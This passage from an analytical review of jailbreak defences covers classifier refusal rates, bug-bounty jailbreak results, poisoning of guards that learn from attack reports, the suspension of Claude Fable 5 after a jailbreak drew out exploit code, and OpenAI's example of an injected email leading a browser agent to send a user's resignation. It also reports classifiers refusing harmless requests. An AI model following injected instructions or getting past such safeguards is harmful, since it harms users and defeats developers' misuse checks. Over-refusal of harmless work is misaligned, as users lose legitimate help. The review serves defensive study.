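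The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% figure from early 2025, but most of that drop came earlier. Their own version of the older system refused only 0.073%, and two intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one.

People then attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one jailbreak that got it to answer more than five of the eight test questions and none that got it to answer all eight. The think tank CNAS (2026) described this as the first time Anthropic's method had let through no universal jailbreaks. The prototype of early 2025 had also let none through, but it refused nearly half of all traffic.

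The improvement in robustness is less certain than the saving in computation. The older system had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and half the questions between the two tests. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a great deal of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the version just before the final one. The bounty hunters had found none for that version, so their failure to find one for the final version is weak evidence that nobody could.

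These gains weaken the 2024 argument in one respect. In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that more work on static defences would achieve much, but it achieved a good deal. Stronger static defences also help against an attacker who needs only one answer, which rapid response can't do, because they lower the chance that the first attempt succeeds.

But exposure depends on both how often new jailbreaks appear and how long each takes to patch, and a better classifier improves only the first. If a patch takes five days, exposure falls from 50% to 10% when new jailbreaks appear every 50 days instead of every ten. Cutting the patch time to one day reduces it further, to 2%. The stronger classifier was also not strictly a static defence, since Anthropic redesigned it around attacks that had beaten the previous one. Better classifiers also leave a developer with fewer successful attacks to learn from,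 which makes a method that can work from a single example more useful.

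## Outside follow-ups, criticism and the Fable 5 patch

Researchers outside Anthropic have mostly studied parts of the cycle separately. Piet and colleagues found that a detector retrained each week on its own labels worked as well as one retrained with human labels for every earlier prompt. Keeping up with gradual changes may therefore take a developer little effort.

The researchers did not use a chatbot provider's traffic, though, because of privacy restrictions. They took many of the jailbreaks from archived copies of a website where people shared and voted on them, and drew each day's sample in proportion to the votes. A popular jailbreak could therefore turn up week after week, which probably made the stream easier to follow than the traffic of a real service, where an attacker has reason to keep a good jailbreak secret.

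### Patching as part of a safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gave fast patching a formal role, though it doesn't cite *Rapid Response*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example is an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer pays people to attack the safeguards and records how long they take to get answers to a representative list of harmful requests. It then estimates how many novices would put in that much effort.

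This developer adds every jailbreak it finds to its training data and updates both the model and the classifiers every 24 hours. These safeguards are awkward to test because a tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of test requests in an afternoon, while someone making a weapon can use only a few answers a day and must spend the rest of the time on other work. Clymer and colleagues would therefore apply the patch after 24 hours or after N successful requests, whichever comes first, where N is the most that a real user could benefit from in a day. If N is ten and the list has 100 requests, the tester gets ten answers before the developer patches the jailbreak. Without this rule, the tester might get all 100, and patching would seem to have no effect.

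The developer also allows itself a month to correct any rise in risk, by strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month is arbitrary. The argument works only if the expected harm would stay below the limit for that month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. A developer would therefore have to estimate whether the low-stakes condition holds. Clymer and colleagues concede that the developer probably couldn't update in time to prevent fast-moving harms, and they leave those cases to future work.

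### Searching for attacks before anyone reports them

The cycle Peng and colleagues proposed starts when an attack on the live system succeeds. The "rapid response loop" in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is meant to start earlier. Atlas is a web browser in which ChatGPT can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. The main threat to it is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that ChatGPT follows them instead of the user's. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, not the attacker as in a jailbreak.

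OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find such attacks. The model drafts an attack, sends it to a simulator and gets back a record of what the browser agent would do, including reasoning that OpenAI does not show to outsiders. It can revise the attack several times before finalising it. In one demonstration, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the new attacks, released the updated version to all Atlas users and strengthened the surrounding safeguards.

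According to OpenAI, the attacking model found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. The main advantage over waiting for real attacks is that OpenAI can find a strategy before anyone uses it successfully against a real user. But the search finds only attacks that the model can generate. OpenAI also feeds in techniques that it sees outsiders using, so its approach is still partly reactive. It published no figures for how much the update reduced successful attacks or how long each cycle takes, so its account shows that a second large developer uses a similar approach, but not how well it works.

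### Vetting what the guard learns from

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that static defences continued to fail against attackers who adapted to them. But adaptive defences, like the spam filters that Biggio and Roli described, can be corrupted through the data they learn from. Huang, Chang and colleagues tested this on their own copy of the rapid response pipeline in *Rapid Poison* (2026), and found that manipulated attack reports can corrupt a guard that learns from them.

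Developers must therefore vet the data an adaptive defence learns from, beyond confirming that each reported jailbreak works. They can have people read samples of the data, limit how much any one source contributes, and test each updated guard on a wide range of harmless requests and older jailbreaks before releasing it.

The hypothetical developer in the safety case would badly need such checks, because it pays strangers for jailbreaks, buys some on black markets and trains on them within a day. Clymer and colleagues dismiss data poisoning because, they argue, nobody able to do it would plausibly want to help novices make pathogens. But an attacker could poison the data for their own benefit, and a saboteur might only want to make the guard refuse ordinary users. OpenAI's loop is probably less exposed, since its own model generates many of the attacks it trains on.

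### The Fable 5 suspension

The most public test of fast patching came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when Fable's classifiers detected requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, they passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

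A bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. It also began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to study new jailbreaks. Anthropic therefore planned from the start to find and fix jailbreaks after release.

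Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers then reaches only fairly harmless material, and the developer can learn from it before anyone gets to something dangerous. However, the wider margin also means that ordinary users have more harmless requests refused. SC Media reported complaints from two security researchers. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said that Fable rejected even a request to read a blog post, and Matt Suiche said that asking it to write secure code triggered the safeguards.

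On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that recalling every model with such a flaw would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

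The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. They had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. CNAS reported that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. It was the first time the US had used these powers to restrict an AI model.

Anthropic then worked with the government on a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable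 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### Two readings of the patch

After learning of a jailbreak, Anthropic retrained a classifier and blocked the technique almost completely within weeks, which is the technical result Peng and colleagues would have hoped for. Anthropic did not say how many examples it used or whether it used proliferation, and its account of the patch doesn't mention the 2024 paper. The 18 days between the order and its withdrawal included negotiations, so that period is a poor guide to how long the retraining took.

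The 99% figure covers only the technique in the report, so it is comparable to the in-distribution test in RapidResponseBench. Anthropic gave no figure for altered versions of the technique, and altered versions of attacks were harder to block in the 2024 tests.

But rapid response assumes that the model stays available while the developer fixes it, and the government did not accept that. There is a reasonable case for its caution. Anthropic itself says that, without safeguards, the model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Three days after launch, officials could hardly be sure that nobody would turn a narrow jailbreak into a broader one. A single new exploit for important software might also do great damage, so the failure might not be low-stakes.

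Anthropic replied that this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the suspension prevented little harm. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and in late June CNAS described the severity as contested. Even if the comparison is correct, it doesn't settle what officials should have done on 12 June with the information they had.

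Withdrawing a model during each patch removes the exposure but causes downtime. If someone reports a jailbreak every 50 days and each fix takes 18 days, the model is unavailable 36% of the time. If each fix takes one day, it's unavailable 2% of the time. Few customers could rely on a model that was gone for a third of the year, so fast patching is valuable under this policy too. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues also includes restricting access, but only as an extreme measure. In June 2026, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide whether a jailbreak was serious enough to justify restricting access.

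### Grading jailbreaks

After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

| Score | What raises it |
|---|---|
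| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | It works on more targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with language models |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

The total sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if the weakness will take a long time to patch, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is only informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious then if it let a model find the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw.

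By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would probably score zero too. The result depends heavily on the first score, and Anthropic, which had the most to lose from a high score, did the testing. A jailbreak's score can also fall because rival models have improved, even though it enables the same attack. That makes sense for measuring how much danger one model adds, but a government may care more about the total danger.

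Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity. It also promised to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock and opened a new channel for outside researchers. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the resulting safeguards for independent testing. These measures should speed up detection and repair. But the promise to start mitigations immediately doesn't commit Anthropic to withdrawing the model in the meantime, so the June disagreement could recur.

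### Loosening the safeguards

Anthropic then worked on reducing false positives. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. Fable could now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and biology coursework, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

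This work took several weeks. An emergency patch can be crude, as the one in June was, because its main purpose is to block an attack. Loosening a classifier safely takes longer, since the developer has to work out which requests are harmless and check that dangerous ones are still blocked. A developer that patches often may therefore accumulate false positives faster than it can remove them.

Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic estimated in *Made with Fable 5.1* that people using its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that allowed Fable to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic was openly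 allowing much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to get. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which does not rule out less serious ones.

Anthropic also relaxed the 30-day data rule, which some customers had disliked. It is introducing a system in which business customers store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. Anthropic says this system will still let it detect and respond to misuse. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention. Anthropic can't study jailbreaks in those customers' past conversations, which weakens the first step of the cycle for them.

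Anthropic loosened the safeguards further with Fable 5.2 in November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic's early tests showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If the cybersecurity figures for the two releases are comparable, cybersecurity blocks had fallen to roughly 16% of their level before Fable 5.1 (0.4 × 0.4). Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the previous ones, but this is harder to establish than the drop in blocks because the evidence depends on how much effort skilled attackers have put into breaking them.
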